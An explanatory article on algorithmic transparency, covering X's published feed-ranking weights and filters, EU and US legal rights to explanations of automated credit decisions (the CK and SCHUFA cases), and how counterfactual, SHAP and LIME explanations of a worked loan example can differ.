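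The May documentation gave the scoring formula but not the values of the weights. A reader could see that a predicted reply raised a post's score and a predicted report lowered it, but could not calculate which of two posts would rank higher.

### The numbers in the August release

X published the working scoring weights on 13 August 2026, along with much of the filtering code. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* cites an estimate that the code was 10 to 15 times its previous size. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through written with the help of AI, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. The model now makes about 60 predictions per post, compared with the 15 that xAI listed in May.

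With these weights, and the same invented probabilities as before, A scores 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.023 = 0.127, and B scores 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.094 = 0.076, so the photo now comes first. The order reversed because two numbers that people chose are different, while the user, the posts and the form of the calculation are the same. Publishing those numbers therefore lets readers explain something about the order that they couldn't explain from the rest of the code.

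The weights are also easy to misread, because they multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of people who have already liked or reported a post. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, translates as "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", and other people calculated that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The ratios are right, but an action's effect on the score also depends on how likely the viewer is to take it. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link only 0.02. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. The formula also does not subtract 234 every time somebody reports a post, though reports could still influence the feed through moderation or later training.

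The walk-through also describes several adjustments to the basic sum:

- If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. If this applied to A, its score would more than double.
- Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent of their score. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction, so B would fall to 0.057 even if its author were someone the user follows and the post were a reply.
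- An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by that author already counted.
- One little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place in the feed.

Each of these rules could be the main reason a user sees one post above another, and anyone can now look them up. The rules also mean that the transformer does not do everything.

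The filtering code also explains why a post can reach its author's followers but no one else. Posts from accounts a user doesn't follow have to pass 26 checks that don't apply to posts from accounts the user follows. Some of these checks use a spam detector tuned to miss very little spam, so it also catches some legitimate posts. An author whose post is filtered this way might think it was deliberately suppressed.

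### Labels for authors, and what X still withholds

At the same time, X released a tool called "Under the Hood" for people who suspect that X is limiting their reach. It lets users download the labels X has attached to their account and posts over the past month. Business Standard reports that X is testing it on a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in that month. The tool shows users which labels apply to them, so they can connect the rules to their own case, which the 18-page reports in Arkansas did not allow. For example, a user who finds a spam label on a post can look up what the code does with that label.

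She still can't find out how the post got the label. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers could use them to avoid detection. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, has said anyone can now run the filtering systems, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That can be true despite the withheld systems if he meant the rules that act on labels. Under Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, the labels would remain in class III.

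The parameters of the live Phoenix model are also private. ETV Bharat reports that outside researchers with early access trained and ran the scoring system themselves. This is good evidence that the published program works, but it doesn't show what the live model predicts, just as someone who trains microgpt on city names learns little about the model trained on people's names.

According to Social Media Today, Coleman has also suggested that users give a language model the code and their account data and ask what affects their posts' visibility. This could save an author a lot of reading and correctly identify a label or a reduction for strangers. But without the live model, the language model can't determine that B had a 3 per cent chance of a reply. Any reason it gives for that number is a guess, even if it fits the post.

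### Cleaner code and a larger unexplained part

The 2023 code described a system built up over years, in which engineers decided what the models should take into account. The early 2026 version is easier to read. One model, Phoenix, handles the ranking, and the surrounding program is a sequence of sources, filters and scorers with descriptive names. The August release is much larger. Phoenix is still at its centre, but Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that about 24 per cent of the code is in Scala, the main language of the older system.

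Removing the hand-engineered features made the code easier to understand but its outputs harder to explain. When a subscriber's post got a multiplier of 4, a reader could see why and argue about whether it was fair. If Phoenix has learned from users' histories to favour certain authors, a reader can't find that preference in any line of code, because a short program can produce a model too complicated to explain. PPC Land wrote of the January release that learned patterns make it harder to understand how the system evaluates a post.

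The rewrite also helps investigators in one respect, because Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates. A researcher with access to the model could change one fact about a post, run the model again and attribute any difference in the score to that change. If the posts influenced one another's scores, she would have to control for all of them.

The difference matters most for political bias, the most common accusation against the feed. A commentator in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk doesn't need to have programmers write his views into the code. A model that has learned that anger keeps people on the platform may favour populist posts anyway, because they provoke more reactions. Reading the code can neither confirm nor refute this. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users, published in *Nature* in 2026 and summarised by Nature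 Asia (2026), found that turning on the For You feed may shift people's opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. The experiment could not show whether the scoring weights, the learned model or the supply of posts caused the effect.

### What an outsider would need besides the code

Bekavac and Mayer list four additions that would remove many of the dead ends:

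1. Documentation of each part that uses a language model, including its prompts, its training objectives and how accurately it assigns each label.
2. The settings in use, including those for different groups in experiments.
3. A list of which programs the feed runs, so that auditors can ignore abandoned code.
4. Releases that keep pace with the live system.

X met part of the second request when it published scoring weights in August, though these were for the newer repository. It has done less well on the fourth. Musk promised in January to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026), but the next major update came nearly four months later, in May.

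The first request has a limit that publishing more can't remove, because a language model may label the same post differently on different runs. X stores the label from one run and reuses it. An auditor who had Grok, its prompts and the post might still not reproduce the label that hid the post, so she would also need the stored label.

Publishing code also doesn't prove that X runs it. In a 2017 article, *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can't normally confirm that published code is the code in use, and that code alone rarely shows how a decision came about, because the result also depends on inputs and operating conditions. They proposed that a company publish a cryptographically sealed record of its program in advance, so that it could later prove a given decision came from that program without revealing the program. According to TechNews'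 *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised a simpler check in July 2026, in which outside reviewers would compare the public code with the running system.

In the European Union, some access doesn't depend on Musk's promises. The Digital Services Act sets rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there, and several of them apply to recommender systems:

| Article | Requirement |
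|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from the design of these systems |
| 38 | Very large platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user |
| 40 | Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks |

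The "main parameters" in Article 27 are the main criteria for choosing posts, not the numbers inside a model. A statement that the feed considers a user's past likes and replies might satisfy Article 27, but it would be equally true of A and B. Researchers could get much more under Article 40. It doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that would exclude code. They present their dead ends as a list of specific things to request. For example, a researcher could ask for the scores of matched posts with subscription status switched on and off, instead of asking whether X favours paying subscribers.

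The European Commission has begun enforcing other parts of the law. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the design of its paid checkmark, its register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of the three findings concerned how X ranks posts.

### Kroll's answer to "nobody can understand the model"

X could hand over all of this and still be unable to explain Phoenix's parameters. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that this would not excuse a company from accounting for its system. People build software for a purpose, and others can examine their choices and assumptions even when nobody can follow the mechanism. They can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and their consequences. Whoever puts a system into use has judged it good enough for the job, so they should be able to produce the evidence for that judgment. Kroll thinks companies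 often benefit from the belief that their systems are impossible to understand, and that governments should not accept that belief.

People at X can answer questions about the choices behind the feed. They decided to rank posts by predicted reactions rather than, say, by what users later report having found worthwhile. They also set the reply weight at 5 and the bonus for mutual followers at 15, presumably after experiments on real users. X could publish what it measured in those experiments, which alternatives it rejected, and whether anyone tested the effect on political content. If the model has learned to favour angry posts, X is responsible even if nobody wrote that preference into the code, because X chose the training goal and could have measured the result.

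The argument depends on records that a company may not have kept or may not want to share. The Arkansas department had lost the data behind the hours of care it allotted, even though people had chosen every number. Outsiders can run some tests, as the *Nature* experiment shows, but only X can change a single scoring weight on the live feed and see the effect.

Kroll's approach also suits a regulator better than the user who saw the parking complaint. Tests across millions of users could show that the feed gives too much prominence to arguments between strangers, and X could then lower the reply weight. The user would learn why such posts are common in her feed, but not which of her past actions led the model to estimate a 3 per cent chance that she would reply to the parking complaint.

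## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

The Digital Services Act opens platforms such as X mainly to regulators and researchers. Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives rights to the people affected. In the leading case on the GDPR right to an explanation, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because it judged her not creditworthy enough. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode Austria, according to heise online's *ECJ*.

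CK could ask two companies for an explanation. The operator that refused her a phone contract had the rating, but the agency had calculated it.

### What CK asked for and what she got

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order and lost. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court gave it two weeks to supply the information or properly justify why it could not.

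By then the agency had told CK that it had calculated her score from certain socio-demographic data, all weighted equally, according to passages of the later EU judgment translated by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law. Even if this was true, it did not explain her result. If age, sex and address each count for a third of a score, a customer still needs to know how her age and address were rated and what score she needed.

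The agency also claimed that it had rated CK as especially creditworthy. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, pointed out that this plainly contradicted the operator's refusal and considered the agency's information very probably false. Alternatively, the operator might have misread a good rating or set an unusually high threshold. CK could not tell which had happened.

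The agency supplied nothing more after the 2019 ruling. CK asked the city of Vienna, the authority responsible, to enforce it. The city refused in January 2020, saying the agency had already done enough, so she took the city to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien. That court could impose a daily penalty until the agency complied, but first it had to specify exactly what information the agency owed her.

### What an explanation would have to contain

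The court appointed a university professor as its expert. His report, which arrived in February 2022, set out the least that CK would need to follow her own score:

- the facts about her that the agency had used as factors
- the number it had assigned to each fact
- the intervals within which different facts receive the same number
- a formula that produces her actual score when these numbers are entered

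He also wanted the agency to state the lowest and highest number possible for each factor, and the nearest points at which her number would have changed. An invented score sheet for CK, with a pass mark of 50, might look like this:

| Fact | Her value | Points | Possible range | Nearest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 33 | 20 | 10 to 30 | 10 below age 25, 30 from age 35 |
| Time at current address | 1 year | 5 | 5 to 25 | 15 from 2 years |
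| Payment record of the area | Middle band | 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 in the low band, 20 in the high band |

She has 35 points. One step up on any single fact would bring her to 45, which is still a refusal, but one step up on any two would bring her to 55, which is enough. She can also see from the range column that a long enough stay at one address would be sufficient by itself, since it would earn 25 points instead of 5. The column doesn't show how many years that takes. The expert also wanted the agency to produce the complete tables so that someone could check the extracts.

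CK would still have to trust that the agency had used this calculation. Many formulas produce 35 from the same three facts, and a company could write one afterwards. The expert therefore proposed that the agency list at least 100 other people it had scored with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's assessment, and document each score in the same way. Alternatively, the court could choose at least 25 of them. If the results cast doubt on the formula, an expert would get access to the agency's systems. Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks test their accounts for the same reason.

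This proposal raised legal problems because the comparison cases contained other people's data and the agency maintained that its algorithm was a trade secret. In February 2022 the Verwaltungsgericht Wien referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

### What the Court of Justice held

The CJEU gave its judgment in C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to the court's official press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must cover the method the company "actually applied", and the person must be able to tell from it which facts about her went into the result and what part they played. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not meet this requirement, because it would be equally true of every customer. The court also required the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easy to access,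 as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

The court held that sending someone a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough. According to the passages in datenrecht.ch, it took the same view of a detailed description of every step. Even a complete and correct printout of the 3,504 multiplications by learned weights behind one letter in microgpt would not meet this standard. The one sentence about averaging that the Robodebt letters left out would come much closer to meeting it.

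A company cannot avoid the duty by saying that its calculation is complicated. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be adequate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For the invented score sheet, this could be a single sentence: "At the age of 35, and after two years at the same address, you would have passed." The court said the Vienna judges could accept this form of explanation, but it did not require every company to use it. The example sentence leaves out the area's payment record, so it would not by itself tell CK which of her data the agency had used.

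The explanation must be good enough for a person to use her rights to give her point of view and contest the decision. For example, if the score sheet wrongly recorded that CK had lived at her address for one year instead of six, she could find the error only if she knew that the agency counted those years.

The court ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would endanger a business secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The expert's 100 comparison cases could therefore go to a judge even if CK never saw them.

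Sending a secret formula to a judge removes only secrecy, one of Burrell's three sources of opacity. The Vienna expert asked for a simple mathematical formula. An agency could supply one for a points table but not for a network with 50,000 parameters.

The CJEU does not decide the dispute behind a question referred to it, so CK's case went back to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since the order giving the agency two weeks to comply.

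### How other Austrian cases used the judgment

As a first step, the authority wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to draw its members' attention to the judgment and to their customers' right to information about credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

The Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment in separate proceedings in May 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had denied making automated decisions and had claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" value of 2, both of which meant very good creditworthiness. The agency also claimed trade secrecy without identifying which information was secret, and did not submit that information to the court despite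 repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

In another case, an energy company called Unsere Wasserkraft refused to supply a customer after the credit agency KSV1870 rated him automatically. The privacy organisation noyb, which brought the complaint, reports in *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) that the authority found the rating unlawful and prohibited KSV1870 from assessing the customer this way again without his consent. The authority also reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and required them to explain their decisions.

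### Articles 15 and 22, and when a score is a decision

CK's right comes from two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

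Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them. If a decision falls under Article 22, which covers automated decisions, they also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. The GDPR's introductory recitals list an explanation of the decision among the safeguards for such decisions, but Article 22 does not. The CJEU settled much of the resulting uncertainty by interpreting Article 15 to include a right to an explanation.

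The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. The article does not apply when a bank employee weighs a score against other evidence and makes up her own mind. It still applies when an employee approves every recommendation, because the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, and a "token review" does not count (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

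Credit agencies used to have a stronger argument that they made no decisions, because they only calculated scores and their customers decided what to do with them. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether Article 22 covers a score that a third party relies on heavily when it makes or ends a contract. The CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that it does, so if a bank relies heavily on a score, producing that score is itself an automated decision.

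Otherwise both companies could have avoided giving an explanation. The bank would have had to explain a calculation it did not know, and the agency that knew it would have had no duty to explain it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CJEU took into account that SCHUFA was best placed to provide the information. The nurses in Arkansas had the same difficulty as the bank when they could only report what the computer had returned.

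### Proving that a score decided something

The SCHUFA judgment also created a new hurdle. If the right to an explanation exists only where a score decided the outcome, someone has to show that it did.

In 2021 an Austrian man asked a credit agency for information. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score in the agency's database. A lower court found that such companies could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or instalments if the score was poor, and it ruled on the basis of that possibility alone. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that any particular decision had been made about him, or how it had affected him.

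The ruling follows from the wording of the two articles, but it can be hard on customers. An online shop can refuse a customer without telling him, by leaving "pay by invoice" off the list of payment methods. If he has never seen the full list, he will not know that the shop removed the option because of his score. That decision would entitle him to the agency's information, but he may need the information to discover that the decision was made.

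Four German cases raised the same issue before the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. SCHUFA's ratings can influence whether people get a loan, a flat or an everyday contract, according to deputies of the party Die Linke in Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of the four claimants a table of the scores it had passed to other companies in the previous year. The table rated the risk for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at those scores.

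SCHUFA won all four appeals on 21 October 2026, but the written reasons are less favourable to it than the result. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports these main points:

- Where a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other.
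- It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret.
- Six higher regional courts had demanded too much proof from consumers.
- The right may not cover the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.
- The claimants must reformulate two parts of their requests, which were too vague.

The cases have gone back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which must examine the scores one by one, so none of the claimants has won an explanation yet. The doubt about the base score follows the same reasoning as the Austrian ruling, since a score that no bank receives cannot have determined a loan decision. However, the German court was more sympathetic to the claimants on proof. Both countries require an actual decision, but a consumer's chances depend heavily on how much evidence of that decision a court expects from someone outside the company.

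### SCHUFA's points score

While these cases were in progress, SCHUFA was replacing the disputed scores. In slides for a German technology law conference, Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria behind SCHUFA's older scores for six industries. Blasek also quotes a description of over 100 criteria as partly hard to explain. SCHUFA says it began working on transparency in 2022, before the CJEU's first ruling.

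The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria. They include how long a person has lived at their current address, the age of their oldest credit card, recent applications for credit and any failures to pay. Each answer earns a set number of points, which add up to the score. SCHUFA has moved from explaining a complicated model to using an interpretable one, in the terms used for recidivism scores. People can add up their own points and see which criterion lost them the most points, without a separate method to reconstruct the reasons.

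Consumer advocates object that a clear calculation can still rest on unfair criteria. Someone who has just moved house or arrived in Germany gets fewer points for having a short history at an address or with a bank, even if they have never missed a payment. The table also does not show why a short stay at an address should predict unpaid bills. This is Sullivan's link uncertainty again, and SCHUFA would need to publish evidence from repayment records to resolve it.

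A transparent score also explains only SCHUFA's part of a refusal. A lender can combine the score with its own records and apply a threshold that the applicant never sees. An applicant with 640 points can check how every point was calculated and still not know whether the lender required 700 or refused her for another reason.

### Has Article 22 changed?

The law differs between the EU and the United Kingdom. Data protection authorities in the EU have long read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, rather than a right people must invoke. The European Commission later tried to change that reading, but in mid-October 2026 Rijo still described the article as a restriction with its original exceptions and safeguards.

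The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. With those safeguards, a British phone company could therefore generally use an automated decision to refuse someone like CK, while an Austrian company would need one of the three exceptions.

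Rijo links the article to the €825 million fine Uber received in 2026 over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover for violating people's rights under this part of the law. A fine gives other companies a reason to comply, but a driver who wants to know why the software flagged her still has to request the information under Article 15.

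### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

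Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. If a bank employee considers an AI system's score and then refuses a loan herself, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 can. The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, must provide the explanation, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

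Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR in another respect. The GDPR applies to automated decisions whether the rules were learned or hand-written, but the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A benefit agency that divided yearly income by 26, as in Robodebt, would probably owe no explanation under Article 86, however much harm the rule caused.

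The date from which Article 86 applies is open to dispute. The Act originally set it as 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so an applicant could argue that her right already exists. The lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems has no practical effect until the rules on those systems apply. An applicant can rely on the right with much more confidence from December 2027.

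### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It normally has 30 days to respond. The refusal triggers this duty whether an employee, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so the applicant does not have to prove that a score was decisive.

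Under Regulation B, a lender cannot give "you failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason for refusing credit. It must name the factors it actually used, but the regulation's official commentary does not require it to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. CK would have learned something from such a notice, though less than the CJEU requires.

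A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company refuses someone because of a credit agency's report. The company must name the agency and provide the score it used, along with the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four. In CK's case, these disclosures would have shown at once whether the agency had given her a good rating.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complicated that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form if that isn't the real reason. If an algorithm cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague an explanation.

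These circulars set out how the bureau interpreted existing law. The bureau can withdraw such guidance without changing the law, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. A lender that cannot say why its model refused someone therefore risks breaking the law even without guidance on algorithms.

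The rules still leave lenders some freedom in choosing the reasons. The commentary gives two acceptable methods for a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 and the applicant has 45 points:

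| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Late payments | 15 | 21 | 24 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects credit history (8 points short) and late payments (6 points short), while the second selects income (18 points short) and credit history (10 points short). Both notices explain the same refusal using the same points table, but an applicant who receives the first would not learn that her income had counted against her.

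## Five ways to explain one loan refusal

Under Regulation B, a US lender can arrive at two different lists of reasons for one refusal, depending on whom it compares the applicant with. Software that explains learned models makes similar choices, usually out of the applicant's sight. An invented lending rule with only two facts is enough to show how this works:

```
score = 20 + 10 × income − 15 × missed payments
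```

Income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed two payments scores 20 + 30 − 30 = 20, so the lender refuses her.

### The points table

The most direct explanation is the calculation itself:

| Item | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 20 |
| Income | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| Missed payments | −15 × 2 | −30 |
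| Total | | 20 |
| Needed for approval | | 50 |

The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) counts linear models like this one among those that need no post-hoc explanation. The applicant can check both facts, redo the sum and work out the effect of any change. She can also see that one missed payment subtracts as many points as £15,000 of income adds, but she can't see why.

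The other four methods are meant for models that have no such table. Because this rule is so small, their explanations are easier to check against the truth than they would be for a network with 50,000 parameters.

### Changes that would reverse the refusal

Two counterfactual explanations are easy to find for this refusal. With no missed payments, the applicant would have scored 50. With an income of £60,000, she would also have scored 50. To find such changes automatically, a program searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x:

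```
minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 50
```

The program only has to run the model and needs no access to its internals, so the method takes little computation and works on any kind of model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, attribute its wide use to a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell.

Somebody has to decide what "close" means. The table shows the size of three possible changes, each measured in three ways. The first measure adds the change in income to the change in missed payments, counting £10,000 and one missed payment as 1 each. The second is the straight-line distance on a graph with the same units. The third is the same as the first, except that each missed payment counts as 2 because a past mistake is hard to undo.

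| Change | Added up | Straight line | Missed payments count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | **2** | 2 | 4 |
| One missed payment and £45,000 | 2.5 | **1.8** | 3.5 |
| £60,000 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

All three changes bring the score to exactly 50, but each is the closest by a different measure. An applicant told about only one might think it was her only way to get a loan.

A change can also be useless as advice. The applicant cannot now make the two missed payments on time, so "no missed payments" helps her only if the lender eventually stops counting them. Researchers call advice that a person can act on "recourse". Huang and Grote report a warning by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that a counterfactual describes a different situation without saying how to reach it, and usually ignores how one fact affects another. Suppose the applicant doubles her income by becoming self-employed,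 but her pay is now irregular and she misses a third payment. She would score 20 + 60 − 45 = 35, and the lender would refuse her again.

### Dividing the shortfall between the facts

The best-known form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), it was originally a way to divide a shared cost among the players who incur it. In a loan decision, the facts take the place of the players. The software that does this is usually called SHAP.

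One version of the calculation starts from a reference applicant. A program replaces the reference applicant's facts with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the result changes at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the changes:

```
share of a fact = average over all orders of
                  (result after replacing it − result before replacing it)
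```

In the invented score, the order makes no difference, because each fact adds or subtracts the same points whatever the other one is. Income's share is 10 × (her income − the reference income), and the share of missed payments is −15 × (her missed payments − the reference number). Everything therefore depends on the choice of reference:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Missed payments | Sum |
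|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000, one missed payment | 45 | −10 | −15 | −25 |
| £30,000, none missed | 50 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| £60,000, none missed | 80 | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| £20,000, three missed | −5 | +10 | +15 | +25 |

Every row is correct. In each one, the two shares add up to the difference between the applicant's 20 points and the reference score. The lender refused her, but in the last row both facts count in her favour because the reference applicant is even worse off.

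In the second row, income has a share of zero because the two applicants earn the same, so it cannot account for any difference between them. Income still mattered to the refusal, since the refused applicant would have been approved if they had earned £60,000.

The order does matter if the program explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score. The lender would approve the reference applicant, who has an income of £60,000 and no missed payments. If the program lowers the income first, the score falls to 50 and the decision stays the same, so the program attributes the refusal entirely to the two missed payments. If it adds the missed payments first, the score again falls to 50, and the program attributes the refusal entirely to the lower income. Averaging the two results assigns half of the refusal to each fact. Two facts have only two orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so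 software usually estimates the averages.

Many programs use a set of references instead of a single person. Averaging the first two rows of the table would give −5 for income and −22.5 for missed payments, measured from an average score of 47.5. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the result as explaining why the applicant got her score rather than the average one, and points out that there may be no real case with the average outcome. For example, if a lender approves 70 per cent of applicants, the average decision is 0.7 of an approval, but each applicant is either approved or refused.

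*The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately instead of accepting the software's default. A refused applicant might reasonably ask to be compared with people who were only just approved. If the lender chose the reference, it could shift most of the blame from one fact to another without telling the applicant anything false.

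### Fitting a straight line nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near the applicant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make up many applicants by slightly altering the real applicant's facts.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give more weight to those who resemble her most.
4. Fit a linear formula, g, to the results, and report its weights as the explanation.

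Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as a single expression, in which f is the model:

```
minimise  sum of closeness(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]²  +  complexity of g
```

LIME measures the complexity of g by the number of facts it uses, so it favors short explanations. The main version of SHAP uses the same expression but takes its definitions of closeness and complexity from game theory.

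LIME can recover the invented score's weights of 10 and −15 exactly, because the score is already linear. For the decision, LIME's answer depends on how much the made-up applicants differ from the real one. Suppose the made-up applicants earn between £20,000 and £40,000 and have missed one to three payments. The best of them scores 45, so the lender refuses them all, and LIME gives both income and missed payments a weight of zero.

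Now suppose the program pairs each income of £0, £30,000 and £60,000 with zero, two and four missed payments. The lender would approve three of these nine people. If all nine count equally, the best-fitting formula adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of approval for every £10,000 of income and subtracts about 17 for every missed payment. These numbers have the right signs and the right ratio, but the formula gives the applicant a 33 per cent chance of approval when the rule is certain to refuse her.

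### When two methods disagree

For the invented applicant, LIME gives income a weight of +10, while the Shapley method gives it −10 when the reference applicant has an income of £40,000 and one missed payment. The two numbers are consistent, because LIME's weight means that a higher income would help her, and the Shapley share means that her income is lower than the reference applicant's. Someone comparing bar charts that show income in opposite colours could easily miss this.

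For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

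Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods on four datasets, using eight models. One measure, sign agreement, is the proportion of the most important facts that two methods both list with the same sign. The two explanations of the invented loan have a sign agreement of one half because they agree only on missed payments.

- On a neural network trained with COMPAS data, which has seven facts per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders.
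- On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they compared whole patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two other methods that compared single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement tended to be greater for models with more inputs and more complicated calculations, which are the ones that most need a post-hoc explanation.

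In a second study, data scientists saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction, with links to the papers describing each method, and chose which to rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A loan applicant would normally see only one explanation and would not know that another method would have given her a different one.

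*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. People would then not have to choose between methods, but two that agree can still both be misleading. The reference table shows that methods can also give different explanations of the same decision that are both right.
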